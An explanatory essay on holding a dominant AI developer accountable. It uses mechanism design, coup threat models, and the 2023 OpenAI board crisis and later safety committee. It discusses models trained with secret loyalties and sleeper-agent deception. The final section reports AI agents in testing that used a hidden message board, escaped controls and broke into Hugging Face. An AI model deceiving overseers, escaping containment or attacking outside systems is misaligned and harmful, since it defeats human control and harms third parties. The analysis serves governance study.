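# How to keep a dominant AI project accountable without splitting it up

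## What does it mean to hold one dominant AI project to account?

A dominant AI project is an AI developer, run by a company or a state, that is so far ahead that no rival can keep it in check by offering an alternative or catching up soon. Nobody holds that position yet. According to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026), many people in the industry are betting that several AI companies can win at once, though an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, named a single dominant lab as the bigger concern.

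If a dominant AI project emerged, governments could try to restore competition by breaking it up or helping others catch up. Or they could leave it whole and give people outside its leadership some means of finding out what it does, and of stopping or punishing it. This second option is a form of accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch professor of public administration Mark Bovens complained that the term had come to resemble a dustbin of good intentions. He defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a parliament, a court or an audit office, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, such as a veto. Publishing information does not meet this definition by itself, because no particular body has to scrutinise it.

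Dominance also has a legal meaning. Since the *United Brands* case of 1978, the European Union's Court of Justice has treated a firm as dominant when its economic strength lets it act largely without regard to competitors, customers and consumers. That test is about market power, but an AI project could lead by a wide margin while selling little, because it keeps its best models for itself. Dominance here therefore depends on the gap in capability and how long the gap will last. The extreme case is a "decisive strategic advantage", which Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, defines in *AGI and World Government* (2026) as a lead large enough for complete world domination. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly all the mental work people do.) *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says a project with such a lead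 could shut down every other AI programme by force and escape political checks. Audits and court orders would not bind the project by then, so any check has to be working earlier.

### What rivals supply

Competitors check one another even when no one requires it. A customer who distrusts one company's model can buy another, and an engineer who objects to a company's conduct can work elsewhere, so management has to take some notice of both. Outsiders can also compare rivals. If one company insists that a safeguard would ruin its product and another ships a product with that safeguard, outsiders have reason to doubt the claim. Rivals also have the skill to examine a leader's systems and a reason to publish what they find, which limits what the leader can get away with.

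A dominant project escapes most of this. Its engineers can still resign, but they would have to leave the most advanced work in their field. Its customers also lose the benefit of competition, which pushes companies to sell their best systems early and cheaply. A project without rivals can withhold its best systems, which widens the gap between its capabilities and everyone else's.

### One project or several

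Some proposals would create a single project on purpose. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, evaluates that idea by its effects on racing, security and the concentration of power.

Competing AI projects have a reason to rush and skimp on safety so that a rival doesn't overtake them. Merging them removes most of that reason. It would also pool the West's compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models), which could extend the lead over China and allow time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. Hadshar and Davidson question how large both gains would be. Regulation could curb racing among several companies, and competition sometimes produces a race to the top, in which companies publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. China might respond to an American merger by merging its own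 projects. The merged American project might be slower and less inventive, and a government that had justified it by the need to beat China would find it politically harder to pause.

It is similarly unclear whether one project would be more secure than several. Anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it. A single project has fewer systems to defend and probably a government's help in defending them, but it is also a more tempting target. If it is big enough, it could have more staff and buildings for spies to exploit than the smaller projects combined.

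They think a single project would clearly concentrate power more, though they are unsure how much more. It would have more resources than any one of several projects, fewer outsiders could expose its malpractice, and it would grow closer to the US government. Its designers could build in checks and balances, but these would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to reverse.

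Their tentative best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good. This depends on regulation being able to curb racing, and on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from AI escaping human control is below 10%. If that chance is much higher, anything that reduces racing deserves more weight. In *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar acknowledges two benefits of centralising: a sole developer has no competitive pressure to cut corners, and fewer people could misuse dangerous capabilities if only one actor had them.

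Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and that the outcome depends on accountability and whether anyone can contest decisions.

### Why a break-up may not be available

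A single project could also come about without anyone planning it. Suppose a leading model costs *C* to train and the whole market yields revenue *R*. Two projects that split the market evenly can both cover that cost if *R* > 2*C*. Hadshar and Davidson use this reasoning to argue that rising costs point to few projects, not necessarily one. But this assumes *R* stays fixed, and two sellers of nearly the same product tend to undercut each other, which shrinks *R*. For this reason, industries with enormous upfront costs and cheap additional customers often end up with one supplier, and economists call them natural monopolies. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, finds many of the same features in advanced AI. It also describes a faster route, in which the first project to automate AI research could use its own systems to improve the next ones and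 leave competitors behind before they automate theirs.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) confirm that competition law allows a firm to win a dominant position on merit but prohibits abusing it. The guidelines deal with conduct that shuts out competitors, and they list harms such as higher prices, lower quality and less choice. A project that trained a dangerous model without excluding anyone might not breach them. This branch of law also moves slowly. According to the timeline in the European Commission's *Application of Article 102 TFEU*, work just to produce the guidelines, rather than to bring a case against a company, ran from March 2023 to September 2026.

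Breaking up the project could itself do damage. Each successor would need a copy of the weights, which gives thieves more places to steal them from, and the successors would start out level, when the incentive to race is greatest. If a hostile state were close behind, the country might lose its lead during the months spent reorganising. A government that owned the project would also have to break up its own property. As a half-measure, Hadshar and Davidson suggest making the leader sell cheap access to nearly its best models, or sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute. Either would keep rivals from falling far behind, but someone would still have to make the leader comply.

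### Three dangers

The most familiar danger is recklessness, where a project trains or releases a system without understanding its risks, or carries on after its safeguards have started to fail. This can happen without anyone intending harm, and a project with no close rivals can still be overconfident.

Hidden use of internal models for private advantage is harder to notice. Companies use new models internally for months before release, and once progress speeds up, a few months' lead could make those models far more capable than public ones. In April 2025, *AI-Enabled Coups* found no requirement to disclose what such models could do. A leader could use them to sabotage competitors' work or lobby for restrictions on them. 80,000 Hours adds that lobbying could be tailored to each member of Congress, and that AI advisers could subtly favour the company that built them. Safety tests of the released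 product would not reveal any of this.

The last danger is that insiders or officials seize political power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that even dictators need other people's cooperation, because soldiers can refuse to fire and civil servants can refuse orders. AI that replaced those people would remove the need for their consent. The authors identify three risk factors.

One risk is an AI workforce with a singular loyalty, meaning that its makers have openly trained it to obey one leader or a small group. This could begin innocently. Managers might argue that ethical limits would hurt productivity and replace senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. The system could later carry out unethical orders that no law forbids.

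A secret loyalty is a hidden version of the same thing. For example, a chief executive could order an obedient AI workforce to train the next generation of models to covertly favour the executive. Those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors, and an army could eventually buy one of them. Outside inspectors may not detect the loyalty because their AI is weaker than the project's.

The remaining factor is exclusive access, where only a few people can use the strongest models for weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy. Executives could demand unmonitored access by citing productivity, and officials could cite national security. Exclusive access strengthens the other two factors because the person who has it can get expert help with hiding a loyalty or arguing for an open one.

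This argument rests on a mechanism rather than an actual case. Researchers have built "sleeper agent" models that conceal a goal until they can act on it, so hidden loyalties are more than speculation, but the deception seen in 2025 was judged basic and easy to discover. Singular and secret loyalties also become dangerous to a state only once governments and armies give AI extensive authority. 80,000 Hours points out that mature democracies almost never suffer coups. The link between dominance and this risk is firmer than the forecast itself. A sole project makes all of this easier because nobody else can inspect or resist its systems, and Forethought rates the risk as significantly higher in that case.

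### A company or a state

Who can check the project depends on who runs it. If a company runs it, the government has far more force than the company and can monitor it and, if alarmed, take it over. For that reason, Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of project to become a de facto world government. But nobody designed corporate governance to control political power. A chief executive might outwit or ignore the board, and even if the board prevailed, the largest shareholders would hold control.

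A democratic state has more legitimacy, but no stronger body oversees it. It can still be checked by its own courts, legislature and voters, and by foreign countries that could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips. Forethought weakly favours a project run by a coalition of democracies, whose members could oppose one another if one turned authoritarian.

Americans are already arguing about whether the government should control AI companies. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. The R Street Institute, in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says every major technological revolution eventually provokes such calls. Stronger government oversight of a company may make it harder for its executives to seize power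 but easier for officials to do so.

### Institutions, levers and tests

Formal power in a company starts with the board of directors, which appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Shareholders normally elect the board. Each director owes the company a legal duty of care and loyalty, which in an ordinary American corporation means serving the shareholders' financial interest. Two legal forms reduce this focus on profit. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. A nonprofit parent is an organisation without shareholders that controls a company, usually by appointing its directors. OpenAI combines the two forms; Anthropic is a PBC, and a trust elects most of its directors. A regulator is a public body outside the company that can demand documents, impose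 fines or forbid conduct, but only as far as a statute allows.

Five mechanisms could restrain a project without splitting it up. An internal veto lets a body within the organisation block decisions, such as a training run or a release, but not make them. In a mandatory outside audit, assessors check the project's claims and conduct against a standard and report to someone outside the project. Whistleblower protection protects employees from being fired or sued for reporting danger. Compute escrow gives a third party, or several jointly, control over the project's chips, and the project keeps access only while it meets agreed conditions. A charter commitment is a promise about conduct in a founding document or published policy, which courts or public opinion may or may not enforce.

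Auditors and whistleblowers mostly supply information, and someone else has to act on it. Bovens describes the same division of labour in government, where audit offices expose mismanagement and leave parliament to apply the pressure. But accountability in Bovens's sense mostly looks back at what has already happened, and it requires only that sanctions be possible. Both conditions are too weak for a project that could do irreversible harm. Six questions make a stiffer test of any lever:

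1. Does the overseer learn of the conduct in time? A report on a training run is of limited use after someone has stolen the model or put it to work.
2. Is the overseer independent of the people it oversees, for its budget, its appointments and its members' next jobs?
3. Does it have the authority to stop or punish? *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, who counts building the capability to sanction as part of accountability.
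4. Will it use that authority when doing so is expensive or unpopular? Formal models of incentives have most to offer here.
5. Will the project obey, or can its leaders and staff make the order unworkable?
6. Can the project, or officials friendly to it, amend the arrangement away?

The last of these matters most for a dominant project, because its influence over its overseers grows with its lead. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while seizing power. They put more trust in safeguards that no leader can remove alone, such as government oversight and terms of service with technical enforcement. They also expect a safeguard to last longer if it places little burden on the project and people are convinced of the reasons for it.

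## What does mechanism design say an effective check needs?

Mechanism design is the part of economics that studies how to start from a desired result and choose rules that would lead self-interested people to produce it, even though each of them knows something the rule-maker doesn't. Economists usually work in the other direction, taking the rules of a market as given and predicting what people will do.

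Private information makes this hard. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions*, the Nobel Prize organisation's introduction to the field, gives the example of Erika, who is thinking of selling her piano to Peter. Neither knows what the piano is worth to the other. Suppose both name a price at the same time and, if Peter's is higher, trade at the midpoint. If both were honest, a sale would happen whenever Peter valued the piano more than Erika. But Erika can gain by overstating her price and Peter by understating his, so some worthwhile sales don't happen. Economists have proved that no voluntary scheme can avoid this loss entirely.

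The staff of an AI project likewise know far more than outsiders about what its unreleased models can do. If a regulator orders the project to pause training whenever it reports a dangerous capability, the project has a reason not to report one, or not to look. Economists call a rule incentive-compatible if honesty is each participant's best choice. To make the pause rule incentive-compatible, the regulator has to ensure that hiding a dangerous capability leaves the project worse off than pausing would.

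The project can also break the rules. Some economists regard an equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing only their own move, as self-enforcing. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) objected that this view considers only legal moves. He called the game people actually play, including illegal moves, the "true game", and counted enforcement as successful when the illegal moves are less attractive than the legal ones. A charter that describes how a board approves new models covers only the legal game. In the true game, managers can also withhold a test result or start a training run without asking.

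### When does a sanction deter?

Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated the chance of conviction and the size of the punishment as things a government can choose. The simplest condition built on that idea says that a project will obey a rule if

*p* × *S* ≥ *G*,

where *p* is the chance of detection, *S* the sanction and *G* the gain from breaking the rule. A 10% chance of a $10 billion fine deters as much as a 50% chance of a $2 billion fine. Inspectors cost money, so a government may be tempted to inspect rarely and fine heavily. That works only while the fine can keep growing, and people who like taking risks respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size.

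The European Union's AI Act caps fines for large providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a project with revenue of about $50 billion, *S* is at most $1.5 billion. Suppose, for illustration, that the project would gain $10 billion by breaking a rule. Even if it were certain to be caught, the project would be $8.5 billion ahead after paying the fine, so no value of *p* can deter it. With a 50% chance of detection, the government would need a $20 billion fine to deter the project, or 40% of its revenue.

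If the overseer can take away the gain as well as impose the fine, the project profits only when it escapes detection, and it obeys if *p* × (*S* + *G*) ≥ *G*. With the same numbers, *p* has to be at least 87%, which is demanding but possible. The power to withdraw a model can therefore matter more than a slightly larger fine. The overseer has to act before the project uses the model to build a better one, because withdrawing it does little after that.

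Dominance makes the condition harder to meet. *G* rises because the prize may be a whole market, or political power, rather than a slightly larger share of sales. *S* shrinks because customers have nowhere else to go, and a government that relies on the project's models for defence would hurt itself by suspending them. A fine based on turnover also has little effect on a project that chooses to sell little. *p* falls because no rival has both the skill and the motive to expose misconduct. In the extreme case, leaders who seize power also control the courts that would have punished them. If they expect to succeed, no later penalty can deter them, so someone has to stop the attempt.

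Fines are also limited when an accident could do more damage than the company can pay for. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, modelled a firm with no assets left to seize after such an accident. The government can encourage such a firm to take care only by rewarding it for a clean record. The reward could be money, a permit or lighter regulation in future.

Suppose care costs the firm $1 billion and raises its chance of avoiding an accident from 90% to 98%. In their set-up, the reward for a clean record must be at least $1 billion ÷ 0.08, or $12.5 billion, to make care worthwhile. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a careless firm and cancelling its reward, the necessary reward drops to about $1.9 billion. Inspections help this much because even careless firms usually avoid accidents, so a clean record is weak evidence of care.

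### Who really decides?

A body with the legal right to decide may still have little control. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) called the legal right formal authority and effective control real authority. They attributed the gap between the two to who has information.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate must choose among several projects whose value neither knows at first. Each puts effort into finding out, and the superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the superior succeeds, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate succeeds, she approves whatever he proposes, because choosing blindly could be worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If a board understands one decision in five and its managers understand nine in ten, the managers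 effectively decide 72% of the time, although the board could legally overrule them every time.

Overload widens the gap because a superior with many decisions can study each one less. Urgency also widens it. Aghion and Tirole observe that directors who first get involved when the annual report arrives usually have to approve it. Having several superiors can also weaken control because each may leave the checking to the others, although they may check more if they distrust one another. A board that meets occasionally to oversee a fast-moving AI project is likely to face both overload and urgency.

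The power to overrule can even leave the overseer with less information. A subordinate whose interests differ enough from his superior's does better to keep quiet, because she could use what he tells her to overrule him. Frequent intervention also gives him less reason to investigate. Aghion and Tirole limit this second result to decisions where nobody knows the right answer in advance. Where everyone already knows what counts as wrongdoing, as with embezzlement, closer monitoring improves behaviour. Overseeing an AI project involves both kinds of decision. Secretly training a model to serve one executive is plain wrongdoing, while judging whether a new safeguard is good enough takes investigation.

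An uninformed overseer can still protect herself from a harmful choice if her subordinate can supply evidence that she can verify. She can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled that choice out. For an AI project, this would mean blocking a release until the developer shows that the model lacks a specified dangerous capability. The people with the most information would then have to produce it. But a developer's assurance that its own tests found nothing alarming isn't verifiable evidence unless outsiders can check the tests.

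### When the watcher sides with the watched

An overseer who learns the truth may not pass it on. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, argued that coalitions inside an organisation can greatly reduce both supervision and communication. If an auditor finds a breach that would cost the project $1.5 billion, the project would pay up to that amount for silence. A heavier fine deters the project but also raises the amount it would pay the auditor to stay silent. Reporting has to be worth more to the auditor than the best offer the project can safely make. That offer needn't be cash, as the project could promise to renew the auditor's contract or provide a well-paid job later.

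Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguished two such deals. The supervisor can misreport what it found, or it can accept payment in advance not to look. The second deal leaves no hidden finding for anyone to discover later. Bac and Kucuksenel found that an employer can ignore it when supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. That condition may hold for a simple check of records but is less likely to hold for a long investigation of a new model.

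Splitting the work among several overseers can make collusion harder. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, showed that dividing tasks and monitoring tools among regulators can protect against capture, even when none of them is selfless. Hiriart and colleagues explain that each regulator has only part of the information, which makes it harder to strike an efficient secret deal with the firm. The benefit depends on how the regulators bargain with the firm, since Laffont and Martimort derived it for regulators whose offers the firm would accept whatever its private circumstances.

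Hiriart and colleagues instead split the work by time, with one body inspecting before an accident and another investigating afterwards. A single agency doing both could spread its favours to a firm over the two stages, and small favours are easier to hide than large ones. With separate bodies, the inspector has to worry that the investigator will uncover both the firm's breach and the inspector's deal with the firm.

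Canada made a similar change in aviation. Its transport department used to set safety standards, run airports and investigate crashes. Concern about the department's independence led the government to create a separate accident investigator. This example illustrates the design but doesn't show whether the separation reduced capture. An investigator for a dominant AI project would also have to investigate near misses, because after an irreversible disaster it would be too late to help. In a model by the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, several corrupt officials who each demand a separate bribe take too much between them.

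### Who guards the guardians?

Every new overseer may need overseeing too. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards. Hurwicz noted that this question seems to call for an endless series of guards, each watching the one before, but he thought there were several ways to avoid this.

Some rules can be enforced without a guard. Hurwicz's example was a car park with spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. Chips that stop working without permission from several key-holders would apply the same idea to AI, although someone would still have to choose the key-holders. Where guards are needed, some are honest. Hurwicz called people with both the integrity and the power to correct lower-level guards "intervenors", and thought they existed but were rare.

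Selfish guards can also enforce the rules if doing so benefits them. Voters can remove an official who tolerates corruption, which gives the next one a reason not to tolerate it. Hurwicz also described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials set up a sting. The arrests advanced the judicial officials' careers and protected them from blame.

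Guards can watch one another in a circle. One protects a treasure, a second watches the first, a third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. This avoids the need for an endless series of guards, but Hurwicz assumed that being watched makes each guard honest. The circle fails if all three collude, and it may also fail if one employer can dismiss them all. Likewise, voters can restrain officials only while elections are free and voters can find out what officials have done. A dominant project that helped the government conceal its conduct or stay in power would weaken that protection.

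### Why sincere promises fail

A project might instead promise to restrain itself. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a problem with such promises: the best plan today may no longer be the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. Economists call this time inconsistency. In one of the paper's examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it says it won't pay for flood defences there. People build anyway because they can foresee that the government will want to protect them once they have.

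This can happen without anyone lying. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, pointed out that Kydland and Prescott's problem arises even among identical households whose goals don't conflict.

Suppose an AI project promises to stop training if a model reaches a certain level of danger. The promise earns it goodwill from recruits and regulators worth $1 billion. The project sees a 5% chance of having to stop, which would cost $10 billion, so the expected cost is $500 million. The promise is therefore worth making, and the project can fully intend to keep it. But if the model reaches the danger level, the project has already received most of the goodwill, and stopping would cost the full $10 billion. Unless conscience or loyalty leads them to keep the promise, the project's leaders will keep it only if breaking it would cost them at least $10 billion.

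An overseer's threats have the same weakness. A government may sincerely threaten to suspend a project that breaks the rules, then find that suspension would disable its own systems or let a foreign rival catch up. If the project expects the government to back down, the threat won't deter it. The threat is more believable if a law requires suspension or gives the decision to a body that wouldn't suffer those consequences, but either arrangement makes it harder to respond sensibly to unforeseen circumstances.

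### A veto as a chain

These problems add up. Suppose managers want to release a dangerous model and a committee has a veto. The committee has to learn of the danger in time, be willing to act, have the right to act, and get the managers and staff to obey. Give these steps illustrative chances of 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5, each assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. The chance that the veto works is

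0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.252,

or about 25%, even though no single step is worse than a coin toss. Strengthening the weakest step helps most. Making the committee's legal right certain would raise the total only to 28%, while raising the chance of obedience by the same amount, from 0.5 to 0.6, would raise it to 30%.

More checks help if they fail for different reasons. Suppose there are three independent checks of this strength, and any one of them can stop the release. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 0.252)³, or about 58%. If all three always fail together, for instance because one person can disable them all, the chance remains about 25%.

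Most real arrangements probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose the three checks learn, decide and hold their rights independently, but all depend on the same staff to carry out their orders. The chance of success is then about 44%. Adding more checks can't raise it above 50%, because half the time the staff won't obey any of them.

| Arrangement (illustrative numbers) | Chance of stopping the release |
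|---|---|
| One check | 25% |
| Three checks that fail together | 25% |
| Three checks that share only the obedience step | 44% |
| Three independent checks | 58% |

These figures don't account for harmless releases blocked by mistake. If each of three independent checks blocks 10% of harmless releases, together they block about 27%. Requiring all three to agree before blocking a release would nearly eliminate those mistakes, but would cut the chance of stopping the dangerous release to under 2%.

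The calculation also treats the chances as fixed, but a project that knows how its overseers work can target the weakest step in their process or try to abolish them. If the project had a 10% chance each year of amending the rules to remove the veto, the veto would have a 59% chance of surviving five years, and its overall chance of working would fall from 25% to 15%. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities for an AI project, and they would differ between a routine release and an attempt to seize power.

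The simple deterrence condition has limits. It puts a money value on political power and treats a company as one person, although shareholders may pay the fine while the executive who broke the rule keeps the benefit. It also leaves out conscience, which may decide whether staff obey an order, and it does not specify who will choose the rules. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* warns that people with the power to choose an institution are likely to pick one that serves their own interests. For a dominant project, those people may include its founders and the officials who depend on it.

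## Why did OpenAI's board lose in 2023, and is its safety committee stronger?

OpenAI's board had about as much legal power as a board can have when it dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023. Yet by the following Tuesday night he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving.

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The subsidiary's investors, of whom Microsoft was by far the largest, could collect profits up to a cap but had no vote. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, chose its own new members and had a duty to make AGI benefit all of humanity. In November 2023 the board had six members. Chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who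 ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. Any four of the six could remove the chief executive.

### Five days in November

On Friday, Sutskever and the three outsiders fired Altman by video call. In a public statement, they accused him of not being "consistently candid in his communications" with the board, but gave no example. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the announcement. The board made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as its chair. Brockman and several senior researchers resigned that evening.

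On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the decision resulted from a breakdown in communication, not from wrongdoing or OpenAI's financial, safety or security practices. Investors were already pressing the board to reverse the decision.

Altman came back to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. Murati had sided with Altman, and the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Around midnight Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

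Most of the staff signed a letter on Monday threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised a job to everyone who came. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced a deal for Altman to return under a new board of former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor, former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo. As concessions to the outgoing directors, Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and an outside law firm would investigate what had happened. Altman regained his seat the following March, when the investigation ended.

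Employees also had money at stake. Before the crisis, they expected to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. The dismissal put that sale in doubt, and it went ahead after Altman returned. But many employees also admired Altman, and the board had given them no reason for dismissing him. Loyalty, confusion and self-interest all favoured signing, so the letter doesn't show which mattered most.

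### Two accounts of the reason

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, the previous directors had acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between them and Altman, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also faulted the directors for acting hastily, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.

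Toner gave a different emphasis in a podcast interview that May. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor replied that the review had concluded that safety concerns did not drive the decision. Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in October 2025 that he had written the outside directors a memo of about 50 pages accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, and that most of its screenshots had come from Murati.

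These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The reviewers examined whether a dispute about safety caused the dismissal. Toner complains that the directors couldn't rely on what Altman told them, and she doesn't point to a particular product that the board thought too dangerous. A part-time board depends on its chief executive for most of what it knows, so a loss of trust affects its oversight of safety even when no safety decision is in dispute. Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Toner was defending her own decision, and the directors who commissioned the review owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back.

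### Where the board's power gave out

The board had the authority to act and, unusually, was willing to use it. It was also fairly independent. The three outside directors held no shares in OpenAI, although one of them ran Quora, an OpenAI customer, and another board member, Ilya Sutskever, worked under Altman.

The board's information was weak. The directors relied on two or three senior insiders, one of whom publicly changed sides within days. Toner said they kept their plan secret because they expected that Altman, if he found out, would do everything he could to stop it. Secrecy let them hold the vote, but they hadn't prepared the staff or Microsoft and had no documented case to show anyone afterwards. The review found that they hadn't expected to destabilise the company.

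The board lost mainly because OpenAI's staff would not obey it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board had formal authority, but Altman had the staff's loyalty and with it much of the real authority. The directors could still have let OpenAI collapse. Employees claimed in their letter that the directors had told executives this would be consistent with the mission. But Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, had a licence to its technology and was offering to hire its staff, so the same research would probably have continued at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no control.

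The board's membership then changed. Altman's supporters could bargain over who sat on it, so they didn't need to rewrite OpenAI's founding documents. Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* in 2024 that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

It is hard to know how far this applies to a dominant project. Staff beat the board partly because a rival could hire them, and a dominant project would have no comparable rival. Threatening to quit would also give staff less leverage if AI systems did most of the work. A board might then enforce its orders more easily, but only if it could take control of the AI systems from the executive it had dismissed.

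### What the 2025 agreements changed

OpenAI's main new check is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which the company created in May 2024 to advise the board (OpenAI, 2024). Its members included Altman. That September, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

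The committee's powers became part of an agreement with Delaware and California when OpenAI changed its corporate structure. OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. State attorneys general supervise charities, and in Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. For OpenAI, those are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). After pressure from both states, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation. The states published their terms in October 2025.

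The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) gives the nonprofit a special class of shares, Class N, with the sole power to appoint directors of the public benefit corporation (PBC) and a power to remove them. On safety and security, these directors may consider only the mission, whereas a PBC's directors would normally also weigh shareholders' financial interests.

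OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair may not sit on the board of the public benefit corporation (PBC). The chair can attend that board's meetings and must receive any safety information given to the board's members. A separate contract is meant to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release, so it doesn't have to prove that the company broke a rule.

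The terms are also harder to abandon than OpenAI's earlier arrangements. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or weaken the Class N shares, and the nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it consents. OpenAI can't end the memorandum without the state's agreement, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. But the memorandum sets no fixed penalty for a breach, and it lets the nonprofit's board give up its Class N shares. It also gives the state a right to notice, but not a veto, if the committee's authority changes.

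### How the committee has used its power

Kolter described the committee's work under oath in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", as quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring. He said the committee had also caused delays many other times by asking for more data before its final review. According to him, nobody had pushed back.

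The power to impose such delays is easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive. The delays are small enough that staff have little reason to revolt, and asking for data first makes managers supply the evidence. But the public doesn't know which models Kolter meant, how long the delays lasted or how much they set OpenAI back. An overseer may meet no resistance because managers respect it, or because it has never asked for a major sacrifice. The testimony shows that the committee has some influence, but not whether it would prevail if OpenAI's managers refused.

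### The Hugging Face incident

The committee faced a harder case in July 2026. During internal tests, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped OpenAI's controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) contain enough detail to reconstruct who knew what.

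| Date in 2026 | Who knew what |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff decide that the tests can continue. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident. The leaders handling it are unaware of the message board. |
| About 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after repairs. |
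| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly reports a break-in. OpenAI has not yet connected it to its own models. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity and then to the link with Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. |

OpenAI had the information almost two months before the disclosure, but it didn't reach the people who needed it. OpenAI admitted that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals, and promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It also had monitoring software that it estimates would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running that software on these tests.

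Much less is public about the committee. In its July disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that the SSC was overseeing the review and receiving regular briefings on new controls. The longer August account doesn't mention the committee. Neither account indicates whether anyone told it about the warnings in May and June, or whether it had a say in restarting the tests. If nobody told it about the warnings, it had no chance to use its power to act on them. That failure would have come a step earlier than in 2023, when the board learned enough to act but couldn't enforce its decision.

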